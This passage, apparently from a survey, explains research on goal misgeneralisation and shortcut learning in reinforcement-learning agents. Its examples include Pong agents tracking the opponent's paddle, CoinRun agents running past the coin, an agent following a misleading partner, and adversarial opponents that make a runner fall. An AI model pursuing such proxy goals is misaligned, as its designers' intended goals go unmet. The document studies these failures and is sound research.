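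The five that collapsed still did better than random play, which scores −20.1 against the frozen opponent. There are several possible reasons. When the opponent returns the ball almost horizontally, the ball arrives near the height of the frozen paddle, so an agent following the paddle will still hit it. The frozen opponent is also easier to beat, since it starts chasing late. The agents may also have been using the ball to some extent all along. We can't tell from the scores which of these explanations are correct.

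### Playing without the opponent's position

Failing these tests is evidence of a shortcut only if Pong can be played without seeing the opponent move. Delfosse and colleagues showed that it can. They trained new SCoBots with the opponent deleted from the list of objects, so the agents could not use its position. These agents averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong, against 17.2 for the SCoBots that had the opponent's position, and they could also play NoEnemy.

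Once the repaired agents could play ordinary Pong, they were certain to succeed in NoEnemy too. The hidden opponent plays exactly as the visible one does, and these agents receive no information about it in either game, so the two games are identical to them. Their score of 17.5 is more informative, because it shows that an agent can beat this opponent without knowing where it is and that the original SCoBots did not need the cue they had come to rely on. The researchers also removed colours, several relations and some redundant joystick actions, so the small difference between 17.2 and 17.5 does not isolate the effect of removing the opponent's position.

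The repaired agents win with steep shots, which the opponent has trouble reaching wherever it is. To hit one, the agent has to strike the ball with the outer 3 pixels at either end of its paddle. According to Delfosse and colleagues, the opponent still catches about 22% of these shots, so the chance that a randomly placed paddle scores is roughly

$$\frac{6}{156} \times 0.78 \approx 0.03,$$

or one attempt in 33. In their experiment, an agent making random moves took 2,230 steps on average to win a point.

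Rewards this rare give a new agent little guidance, so Delfosse and colleagues also tried adding a reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball's height. This cut the average wait for a winning shot to about 820 steps. It also directly encouraged the agent to follow the ball, and they report that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent. They mention this result only briefly and give no separate scores for it. If it is correct, the shortcut can be avoided without removing anything from the agent's input.

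Deleting the opponent from a SCoBot's input was easy because that input is a list. A deep agent receives only pixels, so its designers would have to erase the paddle from every training image or change the training in some other way. One option is to train the agent against the frozen opponent. In *HackAtari*, PPO agents trained this way averaged 18.1 against the frozen opponent, while PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong averaged 16.0 in ordinary Pong and −12.6 against the frozen opponent. PPO can therefore learn to beat the frozen opponent, and the agents trained on ordinary Pong failed because of what they had learned there.

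In the same paper, a few people practised ordinary Pong until they felt comfortable, then met the frozen opponent without warning. Their average score went from −13.7 to −12.2, so the change did not hurt them. But they were already losing badly, so their scores had much less room to fall than those of an agent scoring 16. After their collapse, the PPO agents scored −12.6, about the same as the people. The comparison supports the claim that freezing the opponent doesn't make Pong harder, but it doesn't show that people are better at the game.

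### Were the agents just confused?

The NoEnemy result may have another explanation. A deep network that has never seen Pong with only one paddle might respond to such a picture more or less at random, even if it had been following the ball all along. This is plausible because a purely visual change can ruin an agent's play. In Breakout, the DQN agents' average score fell from 123 to 4 when Blüml and colleagues coloured the paddle and ball red.

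This explanation fits the SCoBots poorly. A decision tree uses only the quantities in its conditions, so hiding the opponent would have made no difference if none of those conditions had involved it. The tree's performance collapsed when the opponent was hidden, which shows that it depended on the opponent's position. This doesn't settle whether the explanation holds for the deep agents, which were trained separately and from pixels.

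Freezing the opponent provides better evidence about the deep agents than hiding it. Hiding the paddle both removes the cue and changes the picture, so either could cause a fall in score. Freezing it leaves both paddles and the ball on the screen with their usual shapes and colours, but the opponent's height no longer shows where the ball is. Agents trained with five algorithms also went from winning to losing heavily when the opponent was frozen, so unfamiliar-looking images can't be the whole explanation.

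The frozen opponent creates unfamiliar scenes. In ordinary Pong, the ball is almost never close to the agent while the opponent's paddle is at a very different height, but in LazyEnemy this happens all the time. Any test that separates two correlated cues will create unfamiliar scenes too. The deep agents may have learned to use the ball and the opponent together, and played badly when the two no longer matched. That would still be reliance on the opponent, since the mismatch wouldn't affect an agent that followed only the ball. IMPALA's result also shows that an agent trained on ordinary Pong can cope with such scenes.

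A more direct test would record where the agent's paddle goes. An experimenter could send the same ball towards the agent repeatedly, with the opponent's paddle frozen at a different height each time. If the agent is using the opponent to find the ball, its paddle should end up level with the opponent's. If it is confused, its paddle should go to no particular place. The final score can't separate these cases, because the agent loses the point either way.

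The answer also affects what to call the failure. Delfosse and colleagues describe it as goal misalignment and compare it to CoinRun, where agents run to the end of the level even when the coin is somewhere else. But the CoinRun agents visibly reach the end of the level, whereas a Pong agent that loses 21–6 may not be achieving any goal. The evidence so far supports calling the Pong failure a shortcut. Before calling it a misgeneralised goal, we would want to see the agent's paddle reliably match the frozen one.

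## What do changes to other opponents and companions reveal?

Agents playing Pong could use the opponent's paddle to find the ball. The Atari game *Amidar* allows a different shortcut. The player runs along a grid of tracks, earns points for covering each stretch for the first time, and dies on touching any of five enemies. The enemies make the same movements at the same times in every game, so an agent could survive by memorising a safe route and ignoring them. It could score as well as an agent that watches and avoids the enemies, until someone changes where they are or how they move.

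### Moving and removing enemies

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a copy of *Amidar* in which they could add, remove or move anything on the board. They first sorted the possible states of a game by whether the agent could have met them. On-policy states are those the trained agent meets when it plays by its own policy. Off-policy states are those it doesn't normally meet but could reach by playing differently. Unreachable states obey the rules of the game, but no way of playing leads to them from the starting position. A board with four enemies is an example, since the game always starts with five. In symbols,

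$$S_{\text{off}} = S_{\text{reachable}} \setminus S_{\text{on}}, \qquad S_{\text{unreachable}} = S \setminus S_{\text{reachable}},$$

where $S$ contains every state for which the game's rules determine what happens next.

An ordinary evaluation covers only on-policy states. To produce off-policy states, Witty and colleagues had the agent take over a game that a person or another agent had started, or made it take 10 or 20 random actions partway through. Sticky actions in the Arcade Learning Environment work in much the same way. But agents explore during training, so an agent may have encountered these states before. An outside evaluator without the training records can't check whether it did, but can be certain that an unreachable state is new to the agent.

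The researchers made five kinds of change before a game began. Two affected the enemies, either removing one to four at random or shifting one up to 20 steps along its usual path. The other three started the player in a random place, added a stretch of track, or marked up to four stretches as already covered. The agent was an improved version of DQN that played from the screen.

Besides the reward, they measured how badly the agent's network misjudged each state:

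$$\text{VEE}(s) = \hat v(s) - v_\pi(s),$$

which is the return the network predicted minus the return the agent went on to collect. A low return might only mean that a state is difficult. A large error means that the network didn't recognise the difficulty.

On the ordinary board, these errors were small and centred on zero. On the changed boards, the network's predictions were consistently too high, and the agent died sooner. The agent did worst when some track was already covered or when it started in a new place. In those cases it mostly stood still and often died without completing a single stretch. In one example, marking one stretch as covered cut the agent's reward to roughly a tenth, even though this left it closer to finishing the level.

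That result makes the enemy changes harder to interpret. A covered stretch of track puts the player in no extra danger, yet it hurt the agent's performance more than moving an enemy did. If the agent plays badly after an enemy is moved, the reason may be that any change to the familiar opening disrupts its play, rather than a specific weakness at avoiding enemies. Both explanations are consistent with an agent that has learned a single route through the game.

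Witty and colleagues also trained new agents on each kind of changed board, to find out how well each could be played. Relative to the original agent's score in the ordinary game, the new agents reached 94% with the extra track, 90% with random starting places, 77% with track already covered and 74% with a shifted enemy. So these four changes had not made the game much harder. With enemies removed, the new agents reached only 14%. Fewer enemies should make the game safer, so the low score probably reflects unsuccessful training and is a poor guide to what a good player would score.

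Agents that began each training episode with 50 random actions collected almost twice as much reward on the changed boards as the original agent. When an enemy was shifted, they did nearly as well as agents that had trained with that change. The original agent's weakness therefore came at least partly from always starting the same way.

### Changing how the enemies move

A shifted enemy still runs along its familiar loop. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *TOYBOX*, went further and replaced the rule that moves the enemies. They tested a trained agent under four rules:

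- **Timetable:** each enemy moves through a fixed list of positions, as it did in training.
- **Amidar movement:** each enemy travels diagonally across the board and reverses direction at the edges, which is how players believe the original game works.
- **Random:** each enemy picks a direction at random at every junction.
- **Pursuit:** each enemy wanders until it has the player in its line of sight, then heads for the player.

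The enemies normally start far from the player, so the agent could score easily at first under any of these rules. To test it sooner, Tosch and colleagues moved the enemies' starting positions close to the player, which they called "ganging up". The agent did surprisingly well. When they watched it play, they found that at the start of the game it was using up its jumps, which let the player pass enemies unharmed.

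They then disabled jumping. This made little difference when the enemies started in their usual positions. When the enemies started nearby, the agent died quickly under all three new rules. It survived under the timetable, but the new starting positions have no effect in that condition because each enemy goes instantly to the next position on its list. The timetable condition therefore serves as a control, showing that the agent could manage without jumping when the enemies went where they always had.

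Tosch and colleagues concluded that their agents may have memorised the paths they had seen rather than learned to avoid enemies. The random rule gives the best evidence, because enemies following it don't try to catch the player, so an agent that watched them should often have escaped. The importance maps that Atrey and colleagues studied in *Amidar* also support this conclusion, since enemies received no more importance when they were close to the player. But a player that is surrounded by five enemies and can't jump may be caught no matter how carefully it plays. Testing people in the same position, or agents trained in it, would show how much of the failure was avoidable. An easier test would be to put one enemy on the agent's usual route, leave a side track open, and see whether the agent takes it.

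The jumps show why experimenters need to watch the agent as well as record its score. The agent in the ganging-up test would have seemed able to avoid nearby enemies if they had looked only at its score. A steady score can also be misleading when a game takes little skill. Randomness in the enemies' behaviour made no difference to how the agent played *Space Invaders*, but Tosch and colleagues found that choosing actions at random already gave fairly good results in their version of the game.

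### Letting the opponent learn

Researchers had to think of the changes in these tests themselves. They can instead train a new opponent against the agent and see how quickly it finds a weakness. *Does DQN really learn?* (He, Rammohan and colleagues, 2022) measures the robustness of Pong-playing agents this way. The researchers fixed the agent's policy, trained an opponent to beat it, and recorded the opponent's score after 6 million steps. A lower score meant a more robust agent.

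An ordinary DQN agent did very badly on this measure. It had trained for 45 million steps against the game's built-in opponent and had perfected a shot that this opponent couldn't return. New opponents learned to beat it 21–0 within about a million steps.

He and colleagues compared it with agents that had trained against earlier versions of themselves. In the Pool scheme, the agent saves a copy of itself every 250,000 steps and plays against one drawn from the five most recent copies. In the Chainer scheme, which starts from the ordinary DQN agent, the agent plays only its immediate predecessor. Once the agent wins by an average of more than 15 points over ten games, it becomes the next opponent. Agents in both schemes occasionally switch sides of the board.

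Agents from later in this training were harder for a new opponent to beat. They also beat the ordinary DQN agent easily. The seventh Chainer agent won by an average of 20 points, and a Pool agent with 25 million steps of training won by 20.4. These agents had trained for little more than half as long as the DQN agent, so extra practice doesn't explain their advantage. The first Chainer agent won by 16.7 points, but this is less impressive because it had trained against that opponent.

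He and colleagues also checked how much information about the ball each network contained. They fitted a linear formula that used the activity in the network's last layer to predict where the ball would reach the agent's side, on a board 82 pixels high. The mean squared error was 277 for the ordinary agent, 212 for Pool and 202 for Chainer, and the formula explained 41%, 55% and 57% of the variation. They give about 1,600 as the error of random guessing, but that makes all three networks look better than they are. An error of 277 with 41% explained implies that always guessing the average position would give

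$$\frac{277}{1 - 0.41} \approx 470.$$

The typical error is about 22 pixels for that constant guess, 17 for the ordinary agent and 14 for Chainer. The self-trained agents' networks carry more information about the ball, but the difference is modest.

A learned opponent, unlike the built-in one, won't necessarily follow the ball while it is moving away. Training against learned opponents should therefore make the opposing paddle a less reliable cue. The results are consistent with this, but an agent could also become harder to beat for other reasons, such as better aim. Running the Pool and Chainer agents against the frozen opponent would test the idea directly.

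### Hiding an opponent that wins by falling over

Training an agent against earlier versions of itself doesn't remove every such weakness. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied simulated robots that had learned to compete in this way over at least 680 million steps. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and another humanoid tries to block it. The usual blocker won 47% of games. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new blocker against this fixed runner. The new blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, yet it won 86% of games because the runner fell over without being touched.

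To find out why, the experimenters hid the blocker from the runner. The runner normally receives the positions of its opponent's joints as a list of numbers. They replaced these numbers with fixed values typical of the start of a game, while the blocker played as before. The table shows the share of games that the blocker won.

| Blocker | Runner can see it | Runner cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 47% | 78% |
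| Trained to beat this runner | 86% | about 1% |

The new blocker won only because its posture affected the runner's policy. A runner that couldn't see it almost always got past. Seeing the opponent did help against the usual blocker, where the runner won 31 fewer games in every hundred when its opponent was hidden. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the runner may use features that help against normal opponents but are easy to manipulate.

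Hiding the paddle in Pong left an unfamiliar gap on the screen, but the runner still received plausible values for its opponent's position. The runner improved, so confusion caused by hiding the opponent's position can't explain the main result.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the runner failed against any opponent that behaved oddly, using one opponent that moved randomly and one that went limp. Each won less than 1% of games against the runner. The random movements also produced activity in the runner's network that was almost as unusual as the activity produced by the new blocker, judged by a statistical model of the network's activity in normal games. So an unfamiliar opponent was not enough to make the runner fall. In a penalty-kick game, however, these two opponents won 30% to 50% of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour may account for more of the failure there.

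The weakness also varied between agents. In a sumo match, where a robot loses if it falls, the trained opponent knelt in the middle of the ring. It beat one wrestler 88% of the time but did less well than ordinary opponents against two others. Four-legged robots were much less vulnerable. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the opponent having fewer joint positions to vary (15 rather than 24), but four-legged robots may also be harder to topple.

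Training the runner further against the new blocker cut that blocker's share of wins from nearly nine in ten to about one in ten. But a runner trained only against the new blocker lost its skill against the usual one. A runner trained against both did better, though the usual blocker still won 57% of games, about ten percentage points more than before. Gleave and colleagues then trained fresh opponents against these retrained runners, and the fresh opponents won at least as often as the first new blocker had. They did so by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, which is a physical tactic, so the extra training seems to have given some protection against being disrupted by an opponent's posture alone.

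An opponent found this way proves that the agent has a weakness, and the agent's worst-case loss rate is at least that opponent's win rate. If the search finds nothing, the agent may be robust, or the search may not have been good enough. The agent's score against a usual opponent doesn't show whether it has such a weakness. For example, the runner that could see did better in ordinary games than the one that couldn't, but far worse against the new blocker.

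### A partner who leads the wrong way

An agent can also come to rely on another actor that helps it. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, trained agents in a three-dimensional world with hills, obstacles and several coloured spheres. The agent earns reward by visiting the spheres in a particular repeating order, in either direction, but isn't told the order. With five spheres, an initial guess has a $2/4! = 1/12$ chance of being right. During training, a scripted bot that knew the order was present some of the time, so the agent could learn the route by following the bot and then continue alone.

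The first sphere always earns 1 point. After that, a correct sphere earns 1 and a wrong one costs 1, and the agent then continues as if the wrong sphere had been its first. Suppose the correct order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. An agent that follows an expert to ten spheres earns 10 points. A misleading partner can go 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 and round again, which makes every step after the first a mistake. An agent that follows it to ten spheres ends on

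$$1 - 9 = -8.$$

Standing still would earn 0, and picking each next sphere at random would earn an average close to 0.

Shah and colleagues ran this test with trained agents. An agent paired with an expert did about as well as the expert. When it was paired with a bot that visited the spheres in the worst possible order, the agent kept following the bot and did far worse than a random policy. The agent's observations include the rewards it receives, so in principle it could have learned from a run of penalties that it should stop following.

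Bhoopchand and colleagues tried other changes to the partner. An earlier version of their paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022), includes another, in which the bot goes wrong halfway through. Each row of the table describes one example episode.

| What the bot does | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Stays away throughout | Fails to solve the task |
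| Shows a correct route, then leaves | Continues on the correct route |
| Shows a wrong route, then leaves | Continues on the wrong route |
| Shows a correct route, then a wrong one | Follows the bot onto the wrong route |

Removing the bot shows that the agent needs it, but not how the agent uses it. The agent might follow the bot anywhere, or it might check the bot's route against the rewards. In either case, it would fail alone and succeed with an expert bot. Its behavior would differ only when the bot led it to the wrong spheres, and when this was tested, the agent followed the bot.

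Another experiment tested whether the agent copied a partner bot that did not mislead it. Following the correct order in either direction earned the same reward, so an agent that merely played better with the bot present would have no reason to prefer the bot's direction. Across 1,000 trials, every correct circuit the agent completed went in the bot's direction. This is much stronger evidence of copying than a few example episodes, although copying a correct route is harmless in itself.

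Bhoopchand and colleagues summarise reliance on the expert in one number. Let $E$ be the expert's score, and let $A_{\text{full}}$, $A_{\text{half}}$ and $A_{\text{solo}}$ be the agent's scores with the expert present for the whole episode, for the first half, and not at all. Then

$$\text{CT} = \frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E} + \frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{half}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E}.$$

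An agent that can only follow earns $E$ when the expert stays throughout, half of $E$ when the expert leaves midway, and nothing alone, which gives $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 = 0.75$. An agent that also remembers the route gets close to 1. An agent that scores as well alone as with the expert gets 0, but so does one that never scores, so the result has to be read alongside the raw scores. The designers were aiming for 1, but an agent that copies any route can reach it as well as one that copies only good routes, because every partner in the formula is an expert.

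In a small, empty world with four spheres, the number rose past 0.75 to nearly 1 during training, then fell back towards 0. By the end, the agent was working out the order by experiment and outscoring the bot. An agent could therefore stop relying on the bot with more training. In the more complex worlds, however, the training program kept making the tasks harder to hold the number between 0.75 and 0.85, so the agent still benefited from the bot.

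In a follow-up post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, Shah's team write that this example needed "no coaxing at all", whereas some of their other environments needed a lot of adjustment before they produced a clean result. The designers didn't intend to train an agent to follow bad advice, but they did want it to imitate, and they trained it in a world where imitation always earned a reward. Shah and colleagues class the result as goal misgeneralisation because the agent still moves skilfully through the world while it collects penalties.

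Bhoopchand and colleagues accept that description and find the behaviour unsurprising, because the agent had met only near-perfect experts. In the 2022 version, they also tested bots that moved randomly part of the time. The agent could still follow a bot when half of its movements were random, and could remember the route afterwards when no more than about 30% were random. These results show that the agent tolerates clumsy movement, but not whether it would reject a guide that headed for the wrong spheres, because these bots were still heading for the right ones. Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training with a mixture of partners, including some with different objectives, so that the agent has a reason to learn whom to copy.

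It is also unclear whether the agent, once the bot has gone, remembers the order of the spheres or just a path over the ground, since either would take it back to the same places. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest moving the spheres when the bot leaves while keeping their order the same. An agent that remembers the order would go to the new positions, and one that remembers the path would go to the old ones.

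## How can a wrong goal be told apart from a lost skill?

The scores against the frozen Pong opponent did not show whether the agents were skilfully following the wrong paddle or had stopped playing sensibly. Telling the two apart requires a test in which an agent's skill is visible even when it earns no reward. Langosco and colleagues built several such tests, using games with enemies, obstacles or dead ends. An agent that regularly reaches the same wrong place in these games must have got there competently.

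### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, the character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach the coin, which earns 10 points and ends the episode. Nothing else earns points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, too many for an agent to succeed by memorising moves. During training, the coin was always in its usual place at the far right, next to the end wall. They then put the coin in a random place that the character could reach.

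The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

The share of coins an agent collects is a poor measure of whether it is looking for them, because a character crossing the level will touch many coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would touch a coin that it couldn't see. In the notation for interventions, the effect of seeing the coin is

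$$P(\text{coin} \mid do(\text{visible})) - P(\text{coin} \mid do(\text{invisible})).$$

This is zero for an agent that ignores the coin and large for one that seeks it. The agents that had always found the coin at the end of the level missed a visible coin less often than this baseline predicts, so seeing it seems to have affected them somewhat. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin.

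Accidental contact with the coin is very common in *CoinRun*, so an agent that often gets the coin may not be pursuing it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a trained agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got the coin in 55.50%.

With 50,000 levels, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, so the difference of 3.6 points is probably real. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent did better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. An invisible coin is therefore a better baseline than a script, because the same skilled agent plays both versions and only the coin's visibility changes. The researchers also watched the trained agent play, and in one level it kept jumping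 against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

Langosco and colleagues called it a capability failure if the character died or got stuck, and goal misgeneralisation if it reached the end of the level without the coin. However, they counted capability failures in the training levels and goal misgeneralisation in the test levels, so the two rates don't show how often moving the coin caused an agent to die or get stuck. Moving the coin may sometimes have this effect. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' test levels, the agent stayed at the left and never approached the monsters, although it could have reached the coin by jumping straight to it.

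### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test in a maze, where a mouse had always found cheese in the top-right corner. When they placed the cheese at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

In both games, the agent had followed position instead of an object. A second maze test removed position as a cue. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze. The experimenters then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also placed at random. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases, not counting those where it had to pass through the red line to reach it.

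The agent learned the wrong goal if the designers meant it to collect lines, but not if they meant it to collect yellow things. The training reward was the same for both goals.

The agent seemed to favour colour over shape, but in some of the 102 cases it may have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports that the program shrinks each picture of the maze before the agent receives it, and that shrinking made lines disappear about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time.

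Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version with small mazes and objects that stayed visible. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each agent in 1,000 mazes. They measured skill and preference separately:

- **Skill:** the average number of steps an agent took to reach either object. A trained agent took about 4 and a random one about 96.
- **Preference:** the share of mazes in which the agent reached a given object first. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as a full preference.

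When agents chose between a red line and a yellow gem, most kept their skill and strongly preferred the gem. With a green line, most still kept their skill, but many preferred the line. With a blue line, some agents lost their skill.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to how the agents receive colour. The network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and the green grids. An agent that has learned to find its target in the green grid can recognise a green line or a yellow gem, but a pure red line doesn't appear there. Its choice of the gem over the red line then has little to do with valuing colour above shape. This explanation is incomplete. When the researchers removed the background textures, agents' choices between a red and a green line explained 56% of the variation in their choices between a red line and a yellow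 gem.

In the keys-and-chests experiment, the proxy was collecting keys, a useful step towards the intended goal of opening chests. The agent moved through a maze and earned a reward only for opening a chest, which took one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but in testing the ratio was reversed and half the keys were useless.

Langosco and colleagues report that the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. The detour delays the final reward, but with their discount factor of 0.999, a delay of 100 steps only reduces the value of a chest to $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%, of its original value. The agent therefore had only a weak incentive to avoid unnecessary keys.

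The top-right corner of the screen, outside the maze, shows the keys the agent has already collected. The agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these keys while chests remained unopened. This behavior is hard to classify as either a wrong goal or a lost skill, because the agent was evidently still drawn to keys but was no longer competent at collecting them.

### Walking through the wall

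A CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level could be following any of several rules. It might be moving right for as long as it can, or heading for the tall wall that had always stood beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these rules by changing the game again, which also showed that parts of the agent's network were inconsistent with each other.

PPO trains a network with two outputs, called the actor and the critic. The actor gives the probability of each action and is the agent's policy. The critic estimates the return that the agent will collect from the current state. After a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, training compares what happened with what the critic had predicted. In its simplest form, the comparison is

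$$r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $V$ is the critic's estimate. If the result is positive, the action turned out better than expected and the actor becomes more likely to repeat it. Once training is over, the actor plays alone. Researchers can still read the critic's estimates, but these have no effect on what the agent does.

Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned by comparing its estimates for images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. An importance map for the critic highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

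They then changed the end wall so that the character could walk through it. If the actor had learned to seek the states that the critic rated highest, it should have stayed at the wall or come back to it. Instead, the agent kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall, but the character kept walking.

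With no exceptions in 114 cases, the true rate of exceptions is probably below $3/114$, or about 2.6%. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall, and that both were proxies for the intended goal. They add that an agent could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the correct values.

The experiment clearly shows that the agent doesn't stop at the wall, but the wall may still have influenced what the actor learned. Every successful training episode ended at the coin beside the wall, so the agent never had to stop there and had little reason to learn to approach anything from the right. An agent that had learned to head for the wall might overshoot it and lack the skill to turn back. Repeating the test with agents that had also trained on mirror-image levels would help, since they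 would at least know how to move left.

### A formal definition

So far, the evidence that these agents kept their skills has come mainly from watching them. Langosco and colleagues also formally define goal misgeneralisation, basing their definition on *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). That paper uses "agent" more narrowly than usual, to mean a system described by the goal it optimises. A device is a system described by how it responds to each input.

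Any system can be described as pursuing a goal or as following rules, but one description is often much simpler. Newton's laws easily predict the path of a falling stone, and saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain that path. A full list of the responses of a network that plays Go well would be enormous, while "it is trying to win" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

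To turn this into a calculation, let $\tau$ be a trajectory, meaning the record of what a policy did in one episode. The two descriptions give it the probabilities

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

In the first sum, $R$ is a possible reward function, $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ is its prior probability (before anyone saw the trajectory), and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would produce the trajectory $\tau$. The second sum has the same form, but in place of $R$ it uses a device $d$, which is a fixed rule for responding to observations. Langosco and colleagues call the sums the agent mixture and the device mixture because each is a weighted average over possible explanations.

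A policy shows goal misgeneralisation in a changed environment if its reward there is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories. The same quantities indicate which goal it is pursuing:

$$\eta_{\text{agt}}(R \mid \tau) \propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R).$$

Suppose a mouse can move in four directions and takes the best step towards its goal 90% of the time, with the other 10% split equally among the three remaining moves. If it takes a step that is best for reaching the corner but not for reaching the cheese, the odds in favour of the corner rise by a factor of

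$$\frac{0.9}{0.1/3} = 27.$$

Three such steps raise the odds by $27^3$, or nearly 20,000. While the cheese is in the corner, the odds never change.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on four kinds of trajectory in a 20-by-20 grid. In the first, the goal is in its usual place and the path leads straight to it. In the second, the goal has moved but the path still leads to the old place. The third imitates a policy that has memorised one route and starts somewhere unfamiliar. It moves at random for 50 steps or until it crosses the memorised route, which it then follows. In the fourth, the goal has moved and the path leads to the new place.

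The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means the description fits better. The last column gives the probability that the trajectory came from an agent, assuming agents and devices were equally likely beforehand.

| Trajectory | Agent description | Device description | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual goal, reached | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, old place reached | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
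| Start moved, route lost | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, new place reached | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the path to the old place, the log-odds in favor of the agent description are $30 - 14.1 = 15.9$, so the odds are $e^{15.9}$, or about 8 million to one. The path to the new place also counts as goal-directed. The reward distinguishes the two paths, since it is low for the path to the old place and high for the path to the new one.

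Only the capability failure is classified as not goal-directed, and the margin is much smaller than in the other cases. The device description is ahead by about 3, and the probability in the last column corresponds to odds of roughly 14 to 1 in its favor. Neither description fits well. Guessing each of the 50 moves at random from four directions would score $50 \ln 4 \approx 69$, the same as the device description. The device description is ahead only because the agent description does slightly worse than guessing, and it doesn't provide a rule that explains the moves.

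The experimenters scripted all four kinds of trajectory, so the table shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly, but not that it would classify the trained CoinRun agents as goal-directed. The experimenters acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to choose. They also find the division into agents and devices restrictive, because a system of several agents doesn't fit naturally into either class.

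The definition also doesn't say how low the reward has to be. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* gives one possible threshold, calling performance detrimental only if it is worse than the outcome with no agent. In CoinRun, the reward with no agent is zero. An agent that touches the coin in more than half the levels is well above this threshold, whereas the agent that followed a misleading guide to the wrong spheres fell below it. Langosco and colleagues evidently have a higher standard in mind, closer to what a competent coin-seeker would earn.

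Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't use these probabilities and applies to any learning system, not just those trained by reinforcement learning. It requires that the system's behaviour fit some task other than the intended one, and that the system still be capable of the intended task. A system counts as capable if it would need far less further training to do the task well than it would take to learn the task from scratch.

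The classification of a failure can depend on whether the definition requires the agent to be capable of the intended task. Suppose a CoinRun agent runs to the end of the level because it can't recognise a coin away from the wall, and would need long retraining to learn to. By Langosco and colleagues' definition, this could still be goal misgeneralisation, since the agent is goal-directed and earns little reward. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure.

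Armstrong and colleagues ran a relevant experiment, although they designed it to demonstrate their company's own algorithm. After an agent's original 200 million training steps, they trained it for 100,000 more on levels with moved coins, using a reward that the algorithm had inferred. Its success rate was 71.7%, against 59.13% for the ordinary agent. This improvement after so little extra training suggests that the agent already had much of the necessary skill. To apply Shah and colleagues' test properly, someone would also have to train an agent from scratch for the same 100,000 steps.

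### A goal or a direction of movement?

"Move right" may not be a goal. Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving around a small grid with coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent description fitted better, scoring 11.3 against 18.2 for the device description (lower is better). When it followed the walls, the device description fitted much better, scoring 20.1 against 45.6. They note that a simple rule such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains this path without supposing that the triangle wants to avoid walls.

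A character that always moves right across an empty floor would also look like a device. CoinRun is more complicated because the agent has to time its jumps and avoid enemies. A complete list of its reactions would be long, while the goal "get as far right as possible without dying" is short. But someone might find a compact rule, such as "hold right and jump when something is in the way", that predicts the agent just as well. Whether the agent looks like a device then depends on which rules and goals the observer considers simple.

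*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) connects this kind of test with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". On this view, we can ask only how well attributing beliefs and desires to a system predicts its behavior, because there is no observer-independent fact about whether it has goals. Others want a stricter standard. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes a dispute between writers who count thermostats as agents and others who say thermostats only behave as if they were agents.

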